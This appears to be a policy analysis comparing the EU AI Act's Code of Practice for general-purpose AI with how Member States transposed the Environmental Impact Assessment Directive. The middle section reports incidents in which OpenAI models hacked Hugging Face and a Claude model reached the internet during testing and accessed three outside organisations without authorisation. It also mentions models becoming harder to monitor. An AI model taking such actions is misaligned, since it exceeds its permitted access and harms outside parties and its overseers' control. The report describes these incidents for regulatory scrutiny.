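Several of the study's criteria overlap with the Code's requirements, although the study did not grade companies on compliance with the Code itself. The signatories' published policies did not fully meet these overlapping criteria.

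The Code requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four they must always assess. Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

The Code also requires measurable risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. All twelve companies, including all seven signatories, scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition an outsider could check. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives attackers "severe" help, and its tests show that novices complete twice as many steps towards a weapon with the model as without it. Nobody can tell from the policy whether the company should withhold the model.

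The pattern is similar for internal checks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only five of the twelve are outside the Code, so at least two signatories scored zero. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for "risk assurance", which means giving management a separate view of whether the risk process works.

The part of the Code that allocates responsibility for risk was apparently hard to interpret, which partly excuses signatories that left the allocation vague in 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of a single commitment, appeared in October, fifteen months after the Code. It concentrates on the measure that divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, because "the need for clarification is greatest here".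 It includes a detailed checklist for companies.

Signatories also had the excuse that several of the policies were older than the Code and that the Commission had promised them leniency in the first year. A signatory may have given the AI Office a fuller Framework than the policy on its website. The study fairly describes what signatories had told the public by the end of 2025, but it is a poor guide to what the AI Office has received since.

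### What individual developers have made public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish a safety policy and reports on their major models. The timing of these reports matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the first document on the model's safety until about three weeks later. It released Gemini 3 Pro that November and published a report on it under its own safety policy the same month.

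On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code's requirements. OpenAI's account is useful for seeing which practice is supposed to meet which commitment, but the company was describing itself and had an obvious interest in looking well prepared that week.

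Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code. The original version covers cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta finds that a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes described in the framework, and it can't reduce the risk, it promises to stop development. This resembles what the Code requires of signatories, but the framework leaves out loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, which every signatory has to assess. The word "uniquely" also narrows the promise, since a model no more dangerous than a competitor's would not trigger it.

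xAI published a new version of its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after it signed the safety chapter. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and gives numbers where many companies give adjectives. For example, xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, and if it gives dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider can at least check these limits. The second is remarkably lax, because a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

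None of the twelve policies in the study comes from a Chinese company. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer outside the Code, released the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025 but published a detailed safety evaluation only eight months later, in a September article in *Nature*. This broke no rule in the AI Act, because the duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. By comparison, the Code allows a delay of at most three weeks for a Model Report, although that report goes only to the AI Office.

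Public evidence suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assess their models better than Meta and DeepSeek do. xAI is harder to rank because SaferAI rated it slightly lower than Meta in July 2025, even though its policy covers a risk that Meta's original policy left out.

### What confidentiality hides

The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the documents that providers send it. This is reasonable for some contents, since a full description of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help an attacker, but the requirement also hides ordinary facts.

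Outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory submitted its Model Report on the day of release or used the extra 15 business days, or how good the report was. They also don't know how many reports, if any, the AI Office has sent back with questions, or whether Meta has submitted a gap analysis, which might well contain better tests than some signatories' Model Reports.

Developers' environmental reports on projects such as motorways are public under the EIA Directive, so anyone can collect 50 of them and compare their quality. For AI models, only the AI Office can compare what signatories and other developers submit, and it would have to publish its findings in some anonymous form before anyone else could learn from them.

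### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the supervisors as very cooperative before August. After that, they expected each company to have checked whether its models fell under the rules, written its documentation, appointed a representative where necessary, and either signed the Code or found another way to meet the duties its chapters cover.

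Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or an AI system from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

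Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not send the request to every provider, because it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received it.

According to Euractiv, the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose companies that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), instead gives more than 30 as the number of companies that received safety questions, with questions about transparency and copyright following later.

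Euractiv's version is more plausible. The drafters expected the safety duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies, so 30 would be a lot of recipients for questions about stolen models and outside evaluators. The Reuters report also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, the Act's limit for prohibited uses of AI. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts the limit for general-purpose models at 3% or €15 million. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, after which the company risks a fine.

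### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The only two companies known by name to have received formal requests are full signatories. The questions to OpenAI concern its models' hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests were public by 9 October, when the news agency dpa-AFX reported them in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

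By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for the Code because signatories have to keep assessing a model after release, and they can't do so properly if they no longer understand what it is doing.

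Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, therefore, neither company faced a formal proceeding or a fine.

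The Commission might not win such a case, because both incidents happened during testing, which the Act generally exempts. Bloomberg's sources believe the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this.

The incidents cast doubt on published policies as a measure of safety, because Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's study and OpenAI was close behind it in the earlier ratings. But the incidents do not show that the two companies are less careful than their competitors. Both run some of the most capable models in the world through difficult tests, which creates more chances for something to go wrong, and both disclosed what had happened. A developer that tested less would have fewer such incidents to report, and a more secretive one might report none.

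### Have developers outside the Code faced more scrutiny?

The Commission had warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information, but in the public cases, the two companies under the closest scrutiny had both signed the whole Code. This is plainly because of the summer's incidents, since the Commission would have questioned OpenAI even if it had not signed.

Developers outside the Code have also received requests. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code by August 2026, so at least nine of the "more than 30" recipients were not signatories. Virkkunen also told Reuters that the Commission had requested information from Chinese start-ups, and no Chinese developer has signed the Code.

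The August safety request may have favoured signatories in a less visible way. Virkkunen said it skipped some providers already in close dialogue with the Commission. Signatories have more regular contact with the AI Office than other companies, so they may well have been the ones skipped. If so, the Commission did what it had promised and asked more of the companies it knew least about. But Virkkunen didn't say the skipped companies were signatories, and Meta could have been talking to the Commission just as often.

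Missing paperwork, unanswered questions and serious incidents explain the known requests better than signatory status does. That is a sensible way for a small office to choose its targets, but it weakens one practical reason for signing, because signing evidently does not protect a developer once something goes wrong.

### What the Signatory Taskforce does

Signatories and the AI Office have much of their regular contact in the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss how to apply the Code. The European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members.

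According to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, members at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed how information about a model's use after release could add to the tests done before release. For instance, a company might learn from real conversations that users had got around a safeguard in a way its testers had missed. Members also discussed how companies should tell rights holders about the programs they use to copy web pages, including automatic notices when that information changes.

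The most important item was "marginal-risk" clauses. Suppose a signatory is holding back a model because its safeguards against cyber-attacks are not ready, and a competitor then releases an equally dangerous model without such safeguards. Under a marginal-risk clause, the signatory can argue that it may relax its safeguards because attackers already have what they need and its own model would add little risk.

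OpenAI reserved the right to make such an adjustment in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The argument can be correct in a single case, but if every developer accepts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues had warned of the same problem after finding that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. The AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

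These clauses also complicate the comparison between the two groups. A developer outside the Code that releases a poorly tested model can give signatories a reason to lower their own safeguards. The two groups might then look alike only because the signatories had got worse.

The Taskforce is probably the most plausible way that signing could improve a company's assessments. Members hear how the AI Office interprets difficult clauses and can correct their practice before an investigation is needed. They can also press the Office for a more lenient interpretation, but the July meeting is mildly encouraging because the Office used it to discourage an exception that would have suited the companies.

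### Did signing make the difference?

Even if signatories assess their models clearly better than other developers, that would not show that signing the Code was the cause. If careful companies sign and careless ones refuse, the signatories' assessments will be better before the Code has had any effect.

There is good reason to suspect this kind of selection here. OpenAI and Anthropic already did much of what the Code requires, and the same companies tend to volunteer elsewhere. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the Paris Call. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that OpenAI, Google and others submitted their latest models to the US government for voluntary review, while in June the White House was still urging Meta to join them.

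This kind of selection is only a tendency. Meta declined to sign the Code even though it had made the promise in Seoul and signed the White House accord, and a careful company might refuse because its lawyers thought the Code went further than the Act.

A better test is to compare how much each group improved after the signing. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison. A panel of experts grades companies from A to F on safety practices in general, including risk assessment. One edition came out in mid-July 2025, a day before Meta refused to sign and before Google and xAI had agreed to, and the next came out in December.

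| Developer | Code's safety chapter | Grade in July 2025 | Grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | C− | C |
| xAI | Signed | D | D |
| Meta | Refused | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not signed | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | D |

Signing the Code made no visible difference to the companies' grades. Three of the four signatories were already ahead in July. Over the next five months, two signatories rose by one step and the other two did not change. Outside the Code, Meta's grade did not change and the two Chinese developers improved from F to D.

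The test is weak because it covers only seven companies over five months, when the AI Office could not yet fine anybody. A company with an F also has more room to improve than one with a C+. The grades cover much more than the assessment of individual models, so a real improvement in testing could easily disappear in the total. Still, they support the suspicion that most of the gap predates the Code.

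xAI offers the best case for the opposite view. It released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a published safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. It signed the safety chapter on 31 July. On 20 August it published a safety document for Grok 4 along with its new risk policy. A company that selection would not have marked out as especially careful had improved its public record within three weeks of signing.

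The Code may partly explain why xAI acted that summer, but the company had other reasons, including the criticism and the AI Act itself, whose duties for new models began to apply on 2 August. The Act and Google's signing of the Code are likewise both possible explanations for Google's quicker reporting on Gemini 3 Pro.

These causes have since become harder to separate. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Meta therefore has a legal reason to publish and follow such a policy even without signing the Code. If its next policy is as good as Google's, binding law may have brought both companies up to the same standard, so the similarity would not necessarily mean that the Code had failed.

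## Did Member States transpose the EIA Directive on time and correctly?

The Commission has found fault with the environmental assessment laws of at least 17 of the 27 Member States since the Directive began, and several states, including Germany and Spain, passed their laws late. National laws also differ, so under the same Directive a farmer who wants to plough up wild grassland may have to assess the environmental effects in one country but not in another. Article 55 of the AI Act needs no national law, so it has applied in the same words and from the same day to providers throughout the EU.

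A government can pass its law late, omit or weaken something the Directive requires, or pass a sound law that its authorities then ignore. Most of the public evidence concerns late and incorrect laws, because the Commission usually sues over those. Krämer (2020) writes in *The Portuguese environment before the EU Court of Justice* that the Commission seldom goes to court when the national law is correct but an authority has failed to apply it, except in some nature conservation cases.

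### Deadlines and delays

The original Directive and its amendments had five deadlines between them, all listed in the European Commission's guide.

| Directive | Main content | Deadline for national law |
|---|---|---|
| 85/337/EEC | The original duty to assess projects | 3 July 1988 |
| 97/11/EC | More types of project, criteria for screening, minimum content of reports | 14 March 1999 |
| 2003/35/EC | Public participation and access to the courts | 25 June 2005 |
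| 2009/31/EC | Projects to capture, transport and store carbon dioxide | 25 June 2011 |
| 2014/52/EU | Time limits, wider reports, rules on conflicts of interest | 16 May 2017 |

The states that missed these dates are harder to count. According to Krämer, the Commission treats its letters to governments as confidential and is very reluctant to release the studies it orders on whether national laws match EU law. Its implementation reports do not name the states at fault. Krämer advises ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, and is critical of the Commission, but the official wording can be vague. A Commission review quoted by EU Monitor found that the 1997 amendments had "yet to be implemented in full in all Member States", which could mean that one state was late or that all fifteen members at the time were.

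The dates of national laws are only partial evidence of how Member States transposed the Directive. The United Kingdom, then a member, brought its main regulations into force on 15 July 1988, less than two weeks after the deadline. Germany adopted its first general law on environmental assessment in February 1990, about 19 months late, and transposed the 1997 amendments more than two years late.

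Germany did better with the 2014 amendments, adopting its law in July 2017, two months late. Portugal followed on 11 December 2017, according to a later decree, Diário da República's *Decreto-Lei n.º 87/2023* (2023). Ireland's main planning regulations took effect in September 2018, and Spain passed its law that December, almost 19 months late. All four governments had three years to prepare and a checklist from the Commission.

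A delay of two months probably affects few projects, but a longer one can exempt some projects permanently, as it did in Portugal. The Portuguese government began to transpose the original Directive only in 1990 and finished in 1997. It waived the assessment for any project whose permit procedure had started before the 1990 law. A developer who applied for a permit in 1989, a year after the EU deadline, therefore never had to study the project's effects.

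Portugal argued that legal certainty and the rule against retroactive laws required this exemption. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (1999), because the Directive allowed no such exemption. The ruling came more than ten years after the deadline, when many of the exempt projects had presumably been standing for years.

Portugal was also about three years late in transposing a related directive on the assessment of plans and programmes, which was due to be transposed by July 2004. It told the Court that the work was under way and the legislation was complex. Krämer reports that the Court rejected both excuses. In Portugal, Krämer considers late transposition of environmental directives closer to the rule than the exception.

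### Faulty laws and the Commission's response

When the Commission believes that a national law breaks EU law, it starts an infringement procedure. It sends the government a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion setting out the breach, and can finally refer the case to the Court of Justice. The government normally has two months to answer each letter. A formal notice is an allegation, and most procedures end without a judgment.

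The largest group of cases on the EIA Directive began in the summer of 2006, when the Commission wrote to ten states at once. IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, lists the states and describes the common defects in their laws. Some laws did not require an assessment for certain types of project, some had poor rules for screening, and the laws were particularly weak on smaller projects.

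| Country | Date and step | Main defect alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland | Summer 2006, formal notice | Missing types of project, poor screening of smaller ones |
| Estonia | July 2019, formal notice; September 2022, additional formal notice | Threshold so high that it exempts almost all projects of one type |
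| Portugal | October 2019, formal notice; November 2021, reasoned opinion; January 2023, decision to refer | More exemptions than the Directive allows, incomplete screening criteria |
| Belgium | December 2020, formal notice | Gaps in informing authorities and the public, missing time limits |
| Greece | December 2020, reasoned opinion | Missing types of project, no duty to tell the public about some foreign decisions |
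| Slovenia | September 2021, reasoned opinion | Faulty rules on cross-border effects and on protective measures in permits |
| Spain | September 2021, reasoned opinion | Missing types of project, thresholds that exclude projects whatever their effects |
| Lithuania | September 2022, formal notice | Several shortcomings, not specified in the announcement |
| Austria | April 2024, formal notice | Missing projects, weak criteria on location and combined effects |
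| Ireland | July 2019, formal notice; July 2020, reasoned opinion; June 2026, decision to refer | Peat cutting without permission or assessment |

All the cases concern the text of national law except the Irish case of 2026, which is about enforcement. In its *Infringements decisions* for 2020, the European Commission also told Italy to correct its domestic rules.

The defects vary greatly in importance. Among other defects, Belgium had no rule requiring electronic notices, according to EUbusiness' *December 2020 infringements package* (2020), which reprints the Commission's announcement. Without such notices, some people might not hear about a project in time to comment, but the assessment would still take place. Greece had left out large inland waterways and plants that reprocess irradiated nuclear fuel. It has hardly any inland shipping and no nuclear power stations, so these omissions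 probably did little harm.

In its *September infringements package* (2021), the European Commission objected that Spanish law required no assessment for installations that extract or process asbestos. This defect was minor, because the EU has banned asbestos and few developers will want to build such installations. The Commission's more serious objection was to Spain's "exclusion thresholds", which could exempt ordinary projects however much damage they were likely to do.

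After the Commission's first letter, Estonia amended its rules in September 2020, correcting part of its law but introducing a new defect. The Commission found that the new version's threshold for converting uncultivated land or semi-natural areas to intensive farming would exclude almost all such projects from screening, according to its *September Infringements package* of 2022.

### What became of the Portuguese case

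The Commission announced on 26 January 2023 that it would take Portugal to the Court. Its press release, *Environmental impact assessment*, gives two main grounds: Portuguese law exempted more projects than the Directive allows, and it did not fully reflect the Directive's criteria for deciding which Annex II projects need an assessment.

Two weeks later Portugal published a decree to simplify environmental licensing. According to the law firm SRS Legal (2023), it aimed partly to reduce the number of projects for which an authority had to decide case by case whether an assessment was needed. The government had presumably prepared the decree well before the referral, and the Directive allows fixed rules in place of individual decisions. But with fewer individual decisions, it matters more that the fixed rules are correct, and the Commission had just said that Portugal's were not.

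A second decree, on 10 October 2023, dealt with the Directive more directly. Its preamble in the Diário da República maintains that Portuguese law already transposed the Directive and merely needed some clarification to bring it fully into line. Most of the changes are narrow:

- A neighbouring state that a project may affect gets 30 days to say whether it wants to take part, and up to three months to consult its own public.
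- If it takes part, the project cannot receive automatic approval because an authority has missed a deadline.
- The screening criteria now mention the quality and regenerative capacity of soil, land, water and biodiversity, and areas that already breach environmental quality standards.
- The developer's report must cover effects that build up together with those of existing or approved projects.

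The changes to the screening criteria address part of the Commission's complaint. The decree does less to address the complaint that Portugal exempted too many projects.

The Court does not appear to have ruled on the case by December 2026. After the Commission decides to refer a state, it must still lodge an application to start the case, and it often waits while the government changes its law. The October decree may therefore have settled the matter. If so, Portugal corrected its law almost six and a half years after the deadline, without a court ruling.

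### The commonest serious defect: size thresholds

Examining every Annex II project individually, such as a housing estate or a peat-cutting scheme, takes time, and most such projects turn out not to need a full study. A threshold is quicker to apply and more predictable. If the law requires an assessment for holiday villages of 20 hectares or more, a developer with a 5-hectare site knows without asking the authorities that the project does not need one.

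The 1985 text of the Directive, quoted in a judgment on the legal research site Lexploria, expressly allows Member States to set "the criteria and/or thresholds necessary" to decide which Annex II projects to assess. The same judgment quotes the general duty to assess, before consent, all projects likely to have significant effects because of "their nature, size or location". A threshold in hectares accounts for a project's size but not its nature or location.

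The Court first explained the limits of this freedom in *Kraaijeveld* (1996, Case C-72/95). The Dutch municipality of Sliedrecht had approved a plan to reinforce a river dyke, which would have cut off a local firm, Kraaijeveld, from the navigable water its business needed. Dutch law required an assessment only if a dyke was at least 5 kilometres long and had a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. The Sliedrecht works fell below these thresholds, so nobody assessed them.

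The Court held that a Member State may choose its thresholds but may not use them to exempt an entire class of projects in advance. A state that set its threshold so high that practically all dykes escaped assessment would exceed its discretion, unless the exempt dykes, taken as a whole, were unlikely to have significant effects. Whether a threshold such as 5 kilometres for dykes is lawful therefore depends on the likely effects of the projects it exempts, even if the length itself seems reasonable.

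*Commission v Ireland* (1999, Case C-392/96) went further, because the Irish thresholds were not obviously absurd. Irish law required an assessment for:

- peat extraction on a new or extended area of 50 hectares or more
- the first planting of a forest on more than 70 hectares, reduced from 200 in 1996
- the use of uncultivated or semi-natural land for intensive farming on more than 100 hectares

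A company that drained and stripped 49 hectares of untouched raised bog stayed below the 50-hectare threshold, even if that was the whole bog and rare plants grew there. A company that stripped 51 hectares of a bog already ruined by cutting needed an assessment, although the first project would almost certainly do more harm.

The thresholds also failed to account for the combined size of separate projects. Ten operators could each cut 49 hectares of the same bogland, removing 490 hectares in total, nearly ten times the threshold, without any of them needing an assessment. Eight landowners could likewise each plant 60 hectares of conifers in one valley, covering 480 hectares, without an assessment. The forestry rule did count adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, but not land planted by neighbours.

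Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry and bogs of conservation value were steadily disappearing. It relied partly on other laws that protected sensitive sites and objected that the Commission had not proved actual damage.

The Court ruled against Ireland. It held that even a small project can have significant effects in a place where plants, soil or water are sensitive to the slightest change. A state that considers only a project's size, and ignores its nature and location, exceeds its discretion. A state must also make sure that developers cannot avoid the Directive by splitting a project, and that many small projects do not escape assessment when their combined effect is significant. The Commission did not have to prove damage, because the fault lay in the wording of Irish law.

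That last point helps explain why the Commission prefers cases about transposition. When it sued Portugal over a single tourist development in a protected area (Case C-117/02), it had to prove that the project was likely to have a significant effect. Krämer recounts that the Commission failed to prove this and the Court dismissed the case.

Some Member States kept using thresholds based purely on size after the two judgments, which should have ended the practice. The Court found against Ireland again in 2008, over other kinds of farming project, then against the Netherlands in 2009 and Belgium in 2011. The Estonian threshold of 2020 applied to the conversion of uncultivated land, as did one of the Irish thresholds that the Court had condemned 21 years earlier.

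Austria has perhaps the longest record of transposition problems. In 2006 the Commission complained that Austrian law did not properly reflect the Directive's range of screening criteria, according to Agence Europe's *Procedures for improving environmental impact assessments in ten Member States* (2006). In 2013, in a case about Salzburg airport, the Court rejected an Austrian rule that required an assessment for an airport extension only if it was likely to add at least 20,000 flights a year.

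Ten years later the Court considered a plan for a hotel and tower block on about 1.5 hectares in Vienna's historic centre, a World Heritage site. Austrian law required an assessment of an urban development only if it covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. Hardly any project in a dense old city could reach 15 hectares, so the threshold excluded the places where a tall building could do the most harm to cultural heritage. The Court held that the Directive did not allow such a threshold.

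The letter of April 2024 came after 18 years of similar complaints. The European Commission's *April infringement package* objects that Austria assesses some projects only in specific areas, and that its screening criteria give too little weight to combined effects and to sensitive places such as wetlands, river mouths, mountains and forests. The central defect is much the same as in the first letter, although Austria has amended its law several times since then and the Directive itself changed in 2014.

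Governments can reasonably defend exclusion thresholds, because since 2014 the Directive has expressly allowed them to set thresholds below which a project needs neither an assessment nor a screening decision, provided they take account of the Directive's selection criteria. Spain's thresholds were therefore not unlawful merely because they excluded projects. A lawful version might exempt a housing estate below 5 hectares on ordinary farmland, but set a much lower limit, or no exemption, inside a wetland, and count any neighbouring estate towards the limit. Such a rule is harder to write and apply, which removes part of the reason for having a threshold.

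The AI Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP is also a size threshold, and a rather crude one, since the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. Unlike the Irish threshold of 50 hectares, it does not automatically exempt everything below it from the extra duties, because Article 51 lets the Commission classify a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify that. But the Commission has to notice the model first. Nobody screens every model below the threshold, whereas a state that examines Annex II projects case by case looks at each one.

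### Correct laws that authorities do not apply

Ireland changed its law after the 1999 judgment, but for years its authorities did little to enforce the new rules on peat. When the Commission sent its reasoned opinion in July 2020, companies were still cutting peat on a large scale without planning permission or an assessment.

Enforcement has improved since then. The state-owned company Bord na Móna has stopped cutting and is restoring its bogs, largely with EU money, and the Irish Environmental Protection Agency has acted against private operators on sites of more than 50 hectares. But the European Commission's *June infringements package* (2026) finds that significant illegal cutting continues, especially on sites below 50 hectares, where local authorities are not acting. Irish law no longer uses 50 hectares as the threshold for requiring an assessment, but smaller sites still seem to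 go without one in practice.

Deadlines are another example. In the European Commission's *Collection of information and data on the implementation of the revised Environmental* (2024), Austria, Croatia, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden reported typical screening times above the 90-day limit, and Italy reported an average of 11 months. Incomplete applications and permitted extensions may explain some of these delays, but they are unlikely to explain Italy's average.

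### How many projects each state assesses

Until 2017 the Directive did not oblige Member States to report how many assessments they carried out. The 2014 amendments required them to report every six years, and governments sent the first reports in 2023. Three consultancies analysed them in the same study for the European Commission.

Member States averaged about 246 full assessments each in 2022, but the number varied enormously between them. The figures below are for 2021 because some states reported data for only part of 2022. The population rates are approximate.

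| Member State | Full assessments, 2021 | Per million people | Annex II projects screened | Share of those needing a full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1,432 | 134 | None | Not applicable |
| Romania | 835 | 43 | 9,494 | 9% |
| Poland | 1,084 | 29 | 8,574 | 8% |
| Germany | 418 | 5 | 4,147 | 4% |
| Netherlands | 35 | 2 | 896 | 2% |
| Austria | 13 | 1.5 | 78 | 3% |

Greece carried out about 90 times as many assessments per head as Austria. Germany has nearly eight times Greece's population but carried out fewer than a third as many assessments. These differences have little to do with how much each country builds, so they must come mostly from the rules and from how authorities count assessments.

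Greece requires a full assessment for every Annex II project above set thresholds, rather than screening projects individually. Germany screens most of the corresponding projects, and 96% of those screened in 2021 did not need a full assessment. A Greek hotel and a German hotel of the same size could both receive proper attention, but only the Greek one would appear in the statistics as a full assessment.

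The pattern in Germany is normal. Among the respondents with comparable figures, authorities required no full assessment for 95% of the Annex II projects they screened between 2017 and 2022. The share could be this high because Annex II includes many small and harmless projects or because authorities screen too leniently, and the figures are not enough to tell which. Swedish authorities, by contrast, required a full assessment in 54% of the cases they screened in 2022. They may be stricter, or they may only screen projects that already raise concerns.

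Some of the numbers are also incomplete. Denmark reported 14 assessments for 2021, but left out those handled by its municipalities. Only 12 of Italy's 21 regions and autonomous provinces replied, and only 10 of Spain's 17 autonomous communities did. The Belgian region of Flanders reported 109 projects in 2022 under two of its lists and mentioned another 13,318 under a third, which has its own screening procedure. Croatia reported 395 assessments of Annex II projects in 2021 but only 24 screening decisions that led to an assessment, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

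Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Poland averaged about 4,000 assessments a year between 2005 and 2008 and about 1,100 between 2017 and 2022. France's average fell from 3,867 to about 1,000. Of the 16 states with figures for both periods, only Cyprus, Greece, Ireland and Latvia reported an increase. This could mean that governments have weakened the system, or that they have stopped requiring full studies of trivial projects. The study advises against firm conclusions because the earlier figures are based on different questions.

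The number of assessments a state reports therefore does not prove how well it has transposed the Directive. Malta reported only five in 2021 because it is tiny, yet it goes further than the Directive requires by making an assessment compulsory for some types of project that the Directive leaves to screening. A low count is still a reason to look more closely. Austria's 13 assessments in 2021 would be weak evidence on their own, but together with the Court's judgments and the Commission's letter they make a fairly strong case that Austrian law exempts too much.

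### How much did the defects matter?

Defenders of the Directive can say that it eventually worked. Every Member State now legally requires an environmental assessment before consent for the largest projects, and even the states with the worst records carry out assessments every year. The Commission made a similar point in the review of the 1997 amendments quoted by EU Monitor, saying that the slowness of some states did not detract from the general importance that most of them attached to the procedure.

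Many of the defects were also narrow. Throughout the infringement procedures against Belgium, Greece and Slovenia, a motorway in any of those countries still needed an assessment, and the missing rules would have changed little about that assessment. The number of procedures partly reflects how closely the Commission checks. The directive prescribes so many steps that every government can get dozens of details wrong, and the Commission's lawyers can compare each national law with the directive line by line.

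The European Commission wrote in its press release on Portugal that even small deviations in the procedure could make it ineffective. That is an exaggeration if it means every deviation, since the public can still read a printed notice when there is no electronic one. But the remark is right about the rules that decide which projects must go through the procedure, because every later safeguard depends on them. For example, the public cannot comment on a road builder's report if the builder never has to write one.

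Size thresholds belong in this group, and of all these defects, they are the one governments have been slowest to correct. The harm they cause is hard to measure, because exempt projects produce no report and authorities don't list the assessments that should have happened. The Irish bogs are an exception, because the extent of peat loss is visible from the air.

National parliaments transposed the Directive most reliably where it specified exactly which projects to assess. The defence mostly holds for Annex I projects, such as motorways and large airports, where the Directive leaves governments almost no choice. It is much weaker for Annex II, which accounts for about 82% of the assessments in the comparable returns and nearly all the serious disputes.

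Under the Code, companies set their own risk tiers, much as Member States set their own thresholds for Annex II projects. But anyone who wants to complain about a national threshold can read the full law, whereas outsiders see at most a summary of a company's Framework, so they are less likely to notice a tier that is set too high.

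## Who answers when the duty to assess is not met?

If national law wrongly lets a developer skip an environmental assessment, the state is responsible, and the developer may have broken no law. An AI company that fails to assess a model with systemic risk has broken the AI Act and answers directly to the Commission. This is probably the most important difference between the two instruments, because it determines who pays and who can step in if the Commission does nothing.

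### From a faulty law to a fine

An infringement procedure against a state can end in the Court of Justice, but the first judgment normally carries no fine. The Court declares that the state has broken EU law, and the state must correct the breach without delay. If it doesn't, the Commission has to sue again before the Court can order a lump sum, a daily penalty or both.

If a state fails to tell the Commission how it has transposed a directive, the Court can impose a penalty in its first judgment. In a 2019 case against Belgium, quoted in the European Commission's guide, the Court held that a state must name the national rule that transposes each provision. But it refused to extend first-judgment penalties to laws that transpose a directive incorrectly, because a government should be able to dispute the Commission's reading without immediately risking a fine.

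That is fair to governments, but it has the odd result that a state that passes no law risks a penalty straight away, while one that passes a faulty law on time can lose one case without a penalty. The size thresholds in Ireland and Austria were examples of such faults.

### What a neighbour can do: the Wells case

A directive binds states, so it cannot by itself impose duties on a private developer. If national law doesn't require a quarry owner to have an assessment, nobody can sue the owner for ignoring the EIA Directive. However, a neighbour can rely on the Directive in a national court against the authority that granted the permit, which lawyers call direct effect. But a successful claim also hurts the owner, who may lose the permit.

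The Court of Justice of the European Communities dealt with this problem in *Wells* (Case C-201/02, 2004). Delena Wells had bought a house in 1984 on the road between the two halves of Conygar Quarry in England. The quarry had a permission from 1947 but had long been idle. Its owners resumed work briefly in 1991, and under a British law of that year they would lose the old permission unless they registered it and obtained new conditions. The government set 54 conditions in 1997, and the local authority approved the last details in July 1999. Neither considered whether the quarry needed an environmental assessment, although the area was extremely sensitive.

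In June 1999 Wells asked the government to revoke or modify the permission. When she got no reply, she went to the High Court, which put questions to the Court of Justice.

The British government argued that the permission dated from 1947, decades before the Directive. The Court answered that the new decisions amounted to a new consent, because the owners could not have worked the quarry without them. An assessment was therefore required before that consent was given if the quarry was likely to have significant effects.

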